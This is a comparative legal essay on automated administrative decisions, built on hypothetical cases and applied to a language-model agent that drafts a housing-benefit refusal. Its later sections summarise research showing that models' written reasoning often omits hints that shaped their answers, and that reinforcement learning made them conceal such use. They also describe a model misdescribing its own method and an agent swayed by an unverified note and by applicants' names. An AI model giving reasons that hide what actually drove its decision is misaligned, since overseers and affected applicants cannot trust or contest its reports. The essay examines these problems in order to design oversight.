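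Conticelli reports in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* that the Dutch expert proposed the case from experience. In 2022 an Amsterdam court heard a similar dispute about Covid support. The online form had stopped with a message that the applicant's housing costs were too low. The authority argued that his screenshot of the message was not a decision he could contest. The court disagreed because the message denied his application and gave the reason.

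Most of the experts think Mrs Ratatouille could take her case to court. Zußner and Wang (2026) take this view for Austria and China in *Case 1*, and Charlotte Langer reaches the same result for Germany because the office clearly regards the matter as settled. The US experts are less sure. A US federal court dismissed the claim of a man who had missed a Covid payment because of a computer error, finding that the loss was not a sufficient injury.

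The experts disagree more about what the office did wrong.

| | May software refuse the bonus alone? | What follows from the missing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, if a legal provision allows it and the office has no discretion | The office can still supply reasons in court |
| France | Yes, if the office mentions the algorithm and can explain it | The refusal is void, because it does not mention the algorithm |
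| Italy | Yes, for sorting by fixed rules, but an official must be able to step in | The court examines the software and the rule behind it |
| EU bodies | Only if EU law authorises it with safeguards, or the applicant consents | The refusal breaches the duty to give reasons |
| United Kingdom | The expert names no special rule | Fairness probably required reasons, and the refusal looks arbitrary |

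In France Mrs Ratatouille can have the refusal annulled without proving that she qualifies, but the office may then refuse her again with the proper wording. In Germany the court checks whether she qualifies and grants the bonus if she does. Otherwise the refusal stands, even if the office never gave proper reasons. The French rule gives offices a stronger incentive to disclose that they use software, while the German court is more likely to settle whether she gets the money.

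The statutes differ, but nearly every expert concludes that she is entitled to know why she was refused. Germany's procedure act lets an office omit reasons when it uses automatic equipment and the circumstances do not call for them, but German lawyers now read this exception so narrowly that one commentary calls it dead law. British law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges impose one where fairness requires it.

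The experts disagree about the right to a hearing. The EU expert finds that the office should have heard the applicant before refusing her. German courts would not require this, because a person who applies for a benefit does not yet have anything the office could take away. Most German scholars disagree with the courts. The dispute predates algorithmic decisions and would be the same if an official had refused her by letter.

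### Germany's rule on fully automated acts

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, regulates decisions that a machine issues without human involvement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, trace it to a reform of tax law. In 2016 parliament allowed tax offices to assess taxes entirely by machine, unless something in a case gives an official reason to look at it. Germany has separate procedure codes for taxes, social benefits and general administration. Legislators try to keep them parallel, so they added similar provisions to the other two.

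Section 35a is stricter than the tax rule, which authorises the automation itself. It requires another legal provision to allow automation for that type of decision. The office must also have neither discretion (*Ermessen*), the freedom to choose the outcome, nor a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), the freedom to judge whether a condition is met. According to Langer, legislators did not trust software to weigh competing factors or interpret vague terms, and wanted full automation only where the facts allow a single lawful result.

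Three hypothetical versions of the bonus show when section 35a allows software to decide alone. If the rules grant 5,000 euros to every restaurant whose turnover fell by at least 30%, software may decide alone, provided that a legal provision permits it. If the office "may grant up to 5,000 euros", it has discretion, and an official must decide. A bonus for restaurants in "serious hardship" is harder to classify. German courts usually decide for themselves what such a term means and leave authorities a margin of appreciation only in special situations, such as marking exams. The wording of section 35a might therefore permit automation here, but the legislators did not trust software to apply vague terms, which suggests the opposite.

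Langer assumes that Mrs Ratatouille's bonus has fixed criteria and concludes that the website could lawfully decide. She does not discuss whether a legal provision allowed this. The story mentions no such provision, and without one the refusal would be unlawful, however well the office explained it. The provision would also need to contain the safeguards that the EU Court listed in *Schufa*, because section 35a contains none.

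German authorities have hardly used fully automated systems, partly because of these limits. They far more often use software that advises officials, which German law restricts little. An official could use a program to assess whether each restaurant is in serious hardship and follow its result every time without section 35a applying. Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply under the *Schufa* test. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks this test weakens protection, because influence is harder to prove than the absence of a human. But the Polish job centres would have passed a test that required only that a human take part.

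Conticelli finds that most of the systems reserve full automation for decisions without discretion. Andalusia and Aragon, two Spanish regions, have similar limits in their own laws. In Estonia, opponents of logging challenged felling permits, arguing that AI had issued them even though the forestry authority had discretion. In 2022 a court in Tallinn held that an authority remains responsible for a decision that a program proposes. The forestry authority turned out to have used electronic tools other than AI, which left its staff free to decide. No statute prevented Italy's Council of State from rejecting the limit on automating discretionary decisions in 2019. Italian law at the time did not define an automated decision, and Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, find that it still does not.

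### Learned software and a human signature

The project asked whether it would matter if the bonus website used machine learning instead of fixed rules. Most experts answered that it would not, because a decision is lawful or unlawful however the office reached it, but their explanations varied. The German expert sees little point in using machine learning under section 35a, since simple if-then rules can already make every decision that the section allows. The French expert would let software that nobody can explain assist an official but not decide alone. The Italian courts seem to have worked out how to review rule-based software but not machine learning. The Dutch courts also developed their standard in cases about rule-based programs, and the Dutch experts expect that machine learning would not change much.

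The second case adds a human official to the decision. Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. The local authority consults an AI program that considers population density, traffic, the local economy and her circumstances. The program advises against the licence, and the authority refuses it as contrary to the public interest, without giving further detail. It also refuses to show her the program.

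When a person is formally in charge of the decision, the dispute is mainly about whether the authority explained it and whether the software must be disclosed. The Austrian expert thinks Ms Tramp must be able to understand which factors counted against her, but may not need the source code to do so. The Estonian expert expects that such a program would be open source anyway. In Italy, disclosure would take precedence over a company's claim to confidentiality. US law usually favours the company that wrote the software, with a few narrow exceptions. A Chinese court would weigh the company's trade secret against the public interest.

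### A police warning and a stadium ban

The last case concerns a measure that restricts a person's freedom. The police use an AI system, Project Hooligans Sentinel, to identify potential football hooligans. It picks out Mr Acab, who is heavily tattooed, and the police send him a warning. A supporter of a rival team later accuses him of assault, and he is immediately banned from sporting events and from the area around stadiums on match days.

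The experts agree that Mr Acab could challenge the ban. In Germany and the Netherlands, the authority would need facts about him personally, and an uninvestigated accusation would not be enough. A Dutch judge could also suspend the ban while the case is pending. In Austria, the authority must establish the circumstances itself and may not simply rely on the AI result (Zußner 2026, *Case 7*).

The warning is harder to challenge. German courts would review it because it can influence how he behaves, even though it is not an administrative decision. Dutch law would treat it as a decision if a legal provision makes it a precondition for the ban. In Austria he could challenge it only if the police had issued it as a formal decision. In China, and under the rules for EU bodies, he would have to wait for the ban. People who never receive a ban would then have nothing to challenge, as with the risk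 reports in the SyRI system.

Mr Acab would find it difficult to argue discrimination, because German, Estonian and US equality law do not protect people with tattoos as a group. The UK expert suggests that he could instead call the measure unreasonable if the figures showed that the system flagged tattooed people more often, citing a 1920s judgment that gives the dismissal of a teacher for her red hair as an example of unreasonableness. The Dutch experts would shift the burden of proof to the mayor once the figures raised a suspicion of discrimination.

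Compensation would also vary by country. A German court would compensate him only for the tickets he could not use. An Italian court could also compensate him for non-financial harm, but he would have to prove serious fault in the programming or supervision of the system. A Dutch court would presume that the authority was responsible once the ban had been annulled. In Austria his claim might fail because an official signed the ban, which makes it hard to show that the software caused his loss.

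### Code, statistics and associations

The countries with the most explicit disclosure statutes do not necessarily disclose the most. France's right to source code has exceptions for public safety and the investigation of offences, so Mr Acab would probably not get it. In Italy, where judges developed the principle of knowability without such a statute, the expert would give him access. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, attributes the broader access in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States to courts that reasoned from general principles. A US court, for example, found that Idaho had violated due process by not disclosing the program that calculated disabled adults' benefits.

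In another case, a fraud-detection program flags an unemployed man. Most of the people it flags are foreigners. He has to prove that he is unemployed or repay his benefit with a penalty. In Austria and the Netherlands, the authority could keep the code secret but would probably have to release the number of warnings for each nationality. Those figures would be more useful than the code for showing a difference in treatment. In Germany, a court would not consider discrimination unless he could prove that he was unemployed, and the general equality act does not cover nationality.

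An association of unemployed people might have the time and money to collect such figures. Spanish courts would let it take part in a case, and Italian and Dutch courts probably would too. German, British and Chinese courts would probably refuse. In Austria, the association could request the information itself as a social watchdog.

### How reliable the answers are

The experts predicted what courts would do, and usually one or two people answered for each country. Some of their answers conflict even where the same EU law applies. The French expert treats the data behind Mr Acab's warning as "contextual data" rather than personal data, while the Italian expert treats his tattoos as personal data. The Italian view is correct, because EU law counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data.

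The experts also differ on the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The German and EU experts consider Project Hooligans Sentinel illegal under this ban. The Dutch experts suggest that it could be a high-risk system, which the act allows under certain conditions. The Austrian, Italian and Spanish experts do not mention the ban, which took effect in February 2025, after most of the reports were finished. These differences may reflect what each expert thought of rather than how each country's courts would decide.

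The comparative chapters simplify the national answers further. Conticelli writes that a German court would find the refusal Mrs Ratatouille received unlawful because no human was involved in a discretionary decision, but Langer had assumed the decision was not discretionary. De Bellis lists the Netherlands among the countries whose courts require access to source code, but the Dutch experts say Mr Acab would get only the choices, data and assumptions, in line with the black-box rulings.

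The hypothetical cases also leave out much of what decides real ones. Nobody knows the bonus criteria or whether the website applied them correctly. The experts can take it as given that the system in Mr Acab's case discriminates, whereas opponents of the French benefits score needed the agency's own study to argue that the score did. The experts also don't learn how often officials depart from the software.

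The law has changed since the experts wrote. The Spanish expert doubted that Mr Acab would get the code, but nine months after the reports were finished, the Spanish Supreme Court decided the BOSCO case. Police secrecy may still prevail, but a Spanish lawyer would now have to discuss that ruling. A 2026 Austrian bill would allow applications through a chatbot and fully automated decisions. According to an earlier draft, the automated decisions would extend to administrative penalties.

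## What the rulings would require of language models and AI agents

A chatbot that takes applications, as the Austrian bill of 2026 would allow, normally runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers can also set up such a model as an agent, which acts through other software, such as by searching a register, opening files or filing a letter. Toral Oropesa's *El principio de buena administración en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) names procurement, taxes, grants and the selection of beneficiaries as areas where automated decisions could help public bodies work faster. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that bodies testing high-risk systems may have to assess.

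The European rulings described so far concerned fixed rules, statistical scores and image recognition, so their requirements for text drafted by a language model have to be inferred. In August 2026 the High Court of Gujarat, in India, quashed a cancellation order against a business in Surat because the tax officer had relied on AI-generated court rulings, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026). The court told officials to verify such material strictly and warned them of contempt proceedings. A European court could reach the same result through the duty to give reasons, since an invented ruling cannot support a decision, but a letter in which every citation is genuine is harder to review.

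### A refusal drafted by an agent

Milena, a hypothetical applicant, asks her town for housing benefit for herself and her daughter. Her income is below the limit for a single parent. But the regulation also counts the income of any partner who shares her household, and does not define a shared household.

The town's agent opens Milena's application, her bank statements, two public registers and an old file. It searches the regulation and past rulings, then drafts a refusal. The draft states that she shares a household with her former partner, because he transfers 400 euros to her every month and has registered his car at her address. His income puts the household over the limit. An official reads the draft for four minutes and signs it.

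The old file also contains a 2023 note in which a caseworker wrote that the former partner "probably still lives there". Nobody checked this, and the draft does not mention the note.

Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even if an official signs the refusal. Under *Schufa*, the refusal is an automated decision if officials draw strongly on the agent's drafts, and the town then needs a statute that authorises such decisions and contains safeguards. Whether or not Article 22 applies, the town must give reasons that a judge can review.

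### Instructions that anyone can read

Italy's Council of State held in no. 2270/2019 that people must be able to understand the rule behind the software. A language model makes part of this easy, because the town gives it instructions in ordinary sentences, such as "Treat regular payments of more than 300 euros from a former partner as a sign of a shared household." Milena can read this without hiring an engineer. She can object that the instruction counts child maintenance against parents who are legally entitled to it. The regulation contains no such rule, so she can also ask who had the power to make it. The town can publish all its instructions and the dates it changed them.

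But an instruction does not determine the result the way a line of code does, because the model combines it with everything else in the file, using billions of numerical weights that no person wrote. Published instructions, like the functional analysis in the BOSCO case, therefore leave part of the decision unexplained. In BOSCO the code could supply the missing explanation, but Milena could not learn from a language model's weights how much the 400 euros counted, even if the supplier released them.

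The town can avoid part of the problem by giving the agent less to do. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier research in which a model translates a question into a program that computes the answer. Anyone can check the program's steps, which are the ones that produced the answer. The town could have the agent find Milena's wages in her bank statements and let an ordinary program compare them with the limit. Young notes that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning. Deciding whether two people share a household usually requires such reasoning.

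### The file, the log and the supplier

The Dutch black-box rulings require an authority to disclose its choices, data and assumptions. An agent can leave a better record of the data it used than most officials do. The town can log which pages the agent opened, what it searched for, which passages it found, which model version and instructions it used, and what the official changed in the draft. Milena would learn from this log that the agent had opened the note from 2023. If her former partner's lease for his own flat is on page 180 and the agent never opened that page, she would learn that too. A judge could check that every ruling cited in the letter came from a real database.

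The assumptions are harder to disclose. A model picks up associations from its training texts, for instance between a car registered at an address and a couple living there, and no document lists them. The supplier may refuse to release the training data, and Dutch and Italian courts have differed on whether that excuses the authority. Even the full training data would hardly help Milena, who needs to know whether the car made a difference in her case. To find out, the town must either trust the model's own explanation or run experiments.

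### Whether the letter gives the real reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. The town could save this text and give it to Milena. Toral Oropesa argues that the reasons for an automated decision must identify the factors that determined the result in the individual case, not just refer to a computer system in general terms. *Dun & Bradstreet* similarly entitles a person to know the procedure "actually applied". The written reasoning meets these requirements only if it reflects what produced the answer.

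To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young did this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model.

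The caseworker's note resembles what Young calls a sycophancy hint, an opinion that a model may adopt to agree with somebody. The models acknowledged such hints in 53.9% of cases. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Milena receives the answer as a letter, so a town that keeps the letter and deletes the reasoning destroys the record more likely to contain an acknowledgement.

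These percentages are rough. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and the tests used exam questions, not benefit files. Results also depend heavily on the model. Earlier tests found rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, acknowledge the objection that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable degree of it dangerous. They also describe a model that added 36 and 59 partly by recalling approximate sums but, when asked about its method, described carrying digits as taught in school. Training can widen the gap between a model's reasoning and its explanation. Young cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, led models to use hints more often, yet they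 mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

The explanations are still somewhat useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that people who read a model's explanation better predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, although the benefit depended on how the researchers changed it. Barez and colleagues would keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but would verify it before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

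A town could reply that officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, and that judges do not read officials' minds. This is a good answer where the law allows only one result. If Milena's own income had been over the limit, the refusal would have been correct whatever influenced the draft. The answer is weaker when someone has to weigh the evidence. Monthly payments and a car are weak evidence of a shared household, and a judge who knew about the note would look at them more sceptically. The town can also check software by having it decide the same case again, which is impossible with a person.

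### Running the case again

Suppose the town kept a copy of the file, the instructions and the model version. It runs Milena's case 20 times with the original facts, and 20 more times after each change to them. The results here are invented.

| What the town changes | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 |
| No monthly payments | 16 |
| Car registered elsewhere | 15 |
| No payments, and car registered elsewhere | 14 |
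| No note from 2023 | 4 |

A difference of one or two refusals may be chance. But the agent still refuses the benefit in 14 runs when both of the letter's reasons are removed, and in only four when the note is removed. The town can therefore no longer say the letter explains how the agent reached its result, and it has to find out whether the note is true. Milena gets the kind of counterfactual explanation that the EU Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

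In the first row of the table, the same file led to an approval in three runs out of 20, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A rule-based algorithm would have given the same answer every time. The town could switch this randomness off as far as the software allows, as Young did. The result would then be repeatable but no less arbitrary, since a slightly different wording of the file might still change it. It would be safer to run each case several times and give an official the file without a draft whenever the results differ.

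Researchers have proposed similar checks. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the facts that a model gave as decisive in its reasoning, then checking whether the new answer matches what that reasoning implied. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models on the results of such experiments, and the models became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer.

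Asking the agent what would have changed its decision is easier, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes models' counterfactual explanations of their own decisions as unreliable. It recommends testing each explanation in a new session, because seeing its first answer may bias the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates ten models by whether the change they propose reverses their answer, how small the change is, and whether it concerns evidence that people consider relevant. A benefits office could adopt all three standards. Telling Milena that she would have received the benefit if she were a childless student in another town might be true, but it would not help her appeal.

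Rerunning the model tests only the changes that somebody thinks of, and in a 200-page file the result may depend on a combination that nobody tries. It also requires the version used at the time. If the supplier has withdrawn that version before the hearing, the judge has only the log, so the town's contract should require the supplier to keep it available until the last appeal is over.

### Four minutes and a signature

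Polish caseworkers seldom changed the profile that the software proposed, and officials may be even less likely to change a letter drafted by an AI agent. An official who receives only a score still has to find reasons for the decision and may notice that there are none, whereas an agent supplies reasons with the result. In the study of explanations and prediction, participants who read explanations became more confident as well as more accurate, so an official who reads the agent's reasons may feel sure about a case without having opened the file.

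If reading a whole file takes 45 minutes, an official who reads each file can sign one or two letters an hour, while one who spends four minutes on each draft can sign 15. The agent saves time mostly by removing the reading that would have made the official's involvement meaningful. The town can shorten that reading if the agent links every statement to a page and the official also opens the documents that the agent found but did not use. For refusals, she may have to read the whole file.

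The town can prove such involvement more easily than the Austrian employment service could, because the same log records how long she had the file open and how often she rewrote a draft. Although she still cannot check why the agent reached its result, the decision is her own if she checks whether its reasons are true and sufficient and decides on that basis.

### Criteria that stay the same

In the passenger data ruling and the French decision of 2018, the courts objected to software that changes its own criteria without human control. A town that fixes the model version meets this objection on the narrow reading, but agents can change in other ways. Some consult notes they kept on earlier cases. If an agent recorded in March that officials found car registrations convincing, and relied on that note in June, it revised its criteria without anybody's approval. An agent that searches the open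 internet may also find a different page every week. The town can switch off the agent's memory or have officials approve each entry, and it can limit searches to a dated collection of documents.

Even then, the agent may apply different criteria to different files, such as counting a car against Milena and a shared phone contract against her neighbour. Officials also judge each case on its own facts, as the law often requires. Under the French decision, however, software may decide alone only by rules and criteria that the administration defined in advance. The town could list the permitted signs of a shared household and use an ordinary program to reject any draft that cites others. This would control the wording of the letter, but it would not have stopped the note from influencing the result.

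### Testing for bias

After *Bridges*, a British authority must find out for itself whether its software has an unacceptable bias. Some tests are easier to run on a language model than on the cameras in Cardiff, because the town can copy a file and change only the name. Suppose it does this with 500 files, using a common local name in one copy and a Turkish name in the other. The agent refuses 90 applicants with local names and 116 with Turkish names. In 33 pairs it refuses only the applicant with the Turkish name, and in 7 pairs only the one with the local name. Random variation alone would make the last two numbers roughly equal. A gap this large would point to direct discrimination, which the town could hardly ever justify.

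Changing the names does not reveal indirect discrimination. The agent might treat transfers abroad as a sign of undeclared income, and people with relatives abroad make more of these transfers. To detect this, the town needs to know the origin of real applicants. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed organisations that use AI to process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The article expressly does not require them to test for bias, but a careful town would do so anyway and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

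### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for those it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Milena's case is in this category. If the town bought a general assistant and used it for benefits, Article 25 would treat the town as the system's provider, with the more extensive duties of a developer.

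Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the public authority must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, which Milena's official lacked. The public authority must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short given that the BOSCO litigation lasted seven years. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

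Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They must describe who is affected, what harm could result, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. If the town's assessment left out the influence of old notes, Milena's lawyer could use that omission much as Bridges used the police force's inadequate assessment. Many authorities may struggle with this. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en constitutionele toetsing* (2026) cites a finding by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that developers and users do not really know how to assess or reduce such risks.

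Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone who is significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output, and who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the authority to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, note that legislators deliberately made this right broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. The *Schufa* judgment then removed much of the difference. They conclude that Article 86 must still be broader and cover any use that by its nature can substantially influence the result, although the recital refers only to decisions based predominantly on the output.

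On the broader reading, Article 86 would help Milena even if the official had studied her file and made a genuine decision, where *Dun & Bradstreet* does not help her. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the town also could not avoid the duty to explain by calling the draft mere preparation. They make an exception where the developer's system is outside the high-risk category from the start, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions.

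The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems such as the town's by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Legislators explained that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The Dutch committee had warned in April that a delay would postpone the protection of citizens' fundamental rights. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes the amendments as targeted and the core obligations as unchanged.

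The regulation neither amends nor postpones Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the regulation postpones Article 6, which defines them. Milena could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the published list of uses, and that an authority needs no technical standard to explain a decision. The town has the stronger argument, because under the amended Article 111 the act, apart from its prohibitions, applies to a high-risk system introduced before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply with the act by August 2030.

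| Date | What the AI Act means for a benefits agent |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The town may use sensitive data to test for bias |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86 formally applies, but the definition of high-risk does not |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 apply to newly introduced systems |
| 2 August 2030 | The town must also comply for older systems it has not significantly changed |

As a side effect of the transitional rule, a town that keeps the same model for years so that it can rerun old cases may also put off its duties under the act until 2030. A town that replaces its model in 2028 may have to comply at once. Until the town has to comply, Milena depends on the GDPR and national administrative law, the laws behind the rulings.

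### Systems that are more accurate than officials

One objection to these demands is that they could keep out software that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose a town decides 10,000 applications a year, and its officials get 1,200 wrong while an agent would get 600 wrong. Appeals correct some of these mistakes, but they correct fewer if applicants cannot find out what went wrong.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Corrected on appeal | Mistakes that remain |
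|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who explain their decisions | 1,200 | 480 (40%) | 720 |
| An agent that nobody can question | 600 | 60 (10%) | 540 |
| An agent whose decisions people can contest | 600 | 240 (40%) | 360 |

With these numbers, even the agent that nobody can question leaves fewer people with a wrong decision than the officials do, so the objection is serious even though software also makes mistakes. But most of the courts' demands lead to the third row. Logs, published instructions, reruns and bias tests cost money, but they do not make the agent less accurate, and they reveal errors that the town can then correct in every file.

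The figure of 600 also depends on somebody knowing the right answers. That is possible for an income limit, but for a shared household the town would probably compare the agent's results with earlier decisions by officials or judges. An agent that matches those decisions in 94 of 100 cases may have learned the habits behind them, such as readily believing old notes. It can then repeat the same mistake in every file with a similar note, whereas officials differ from one another, so an applicant may have better luck with the next one.

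The objection is strongest against rules that let software decide without an official only if its decisions can be explained. Under the French decision of 2018, an administration must be able to explain in detail how software that decides alone treated a person's case, and no town can yet do this for a language model that weighs evidence. The law therefore prevents a system that may be more accurate from deciding alone. Officials may still use it for assistance, but reviewing its work carefully takes up much of the time it saves.

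Legislators could reduce this burden with a statute that lets the agent grant applications on its own and leaves every refusal to an official who has read the file. Applicants rarely need to contest a decision that gives them what they asked for. The town would pay some benefits by mistake, and reclaiming them could hurt families who had already spent the money, so the statute would also have to limit when the town may reclaim them.
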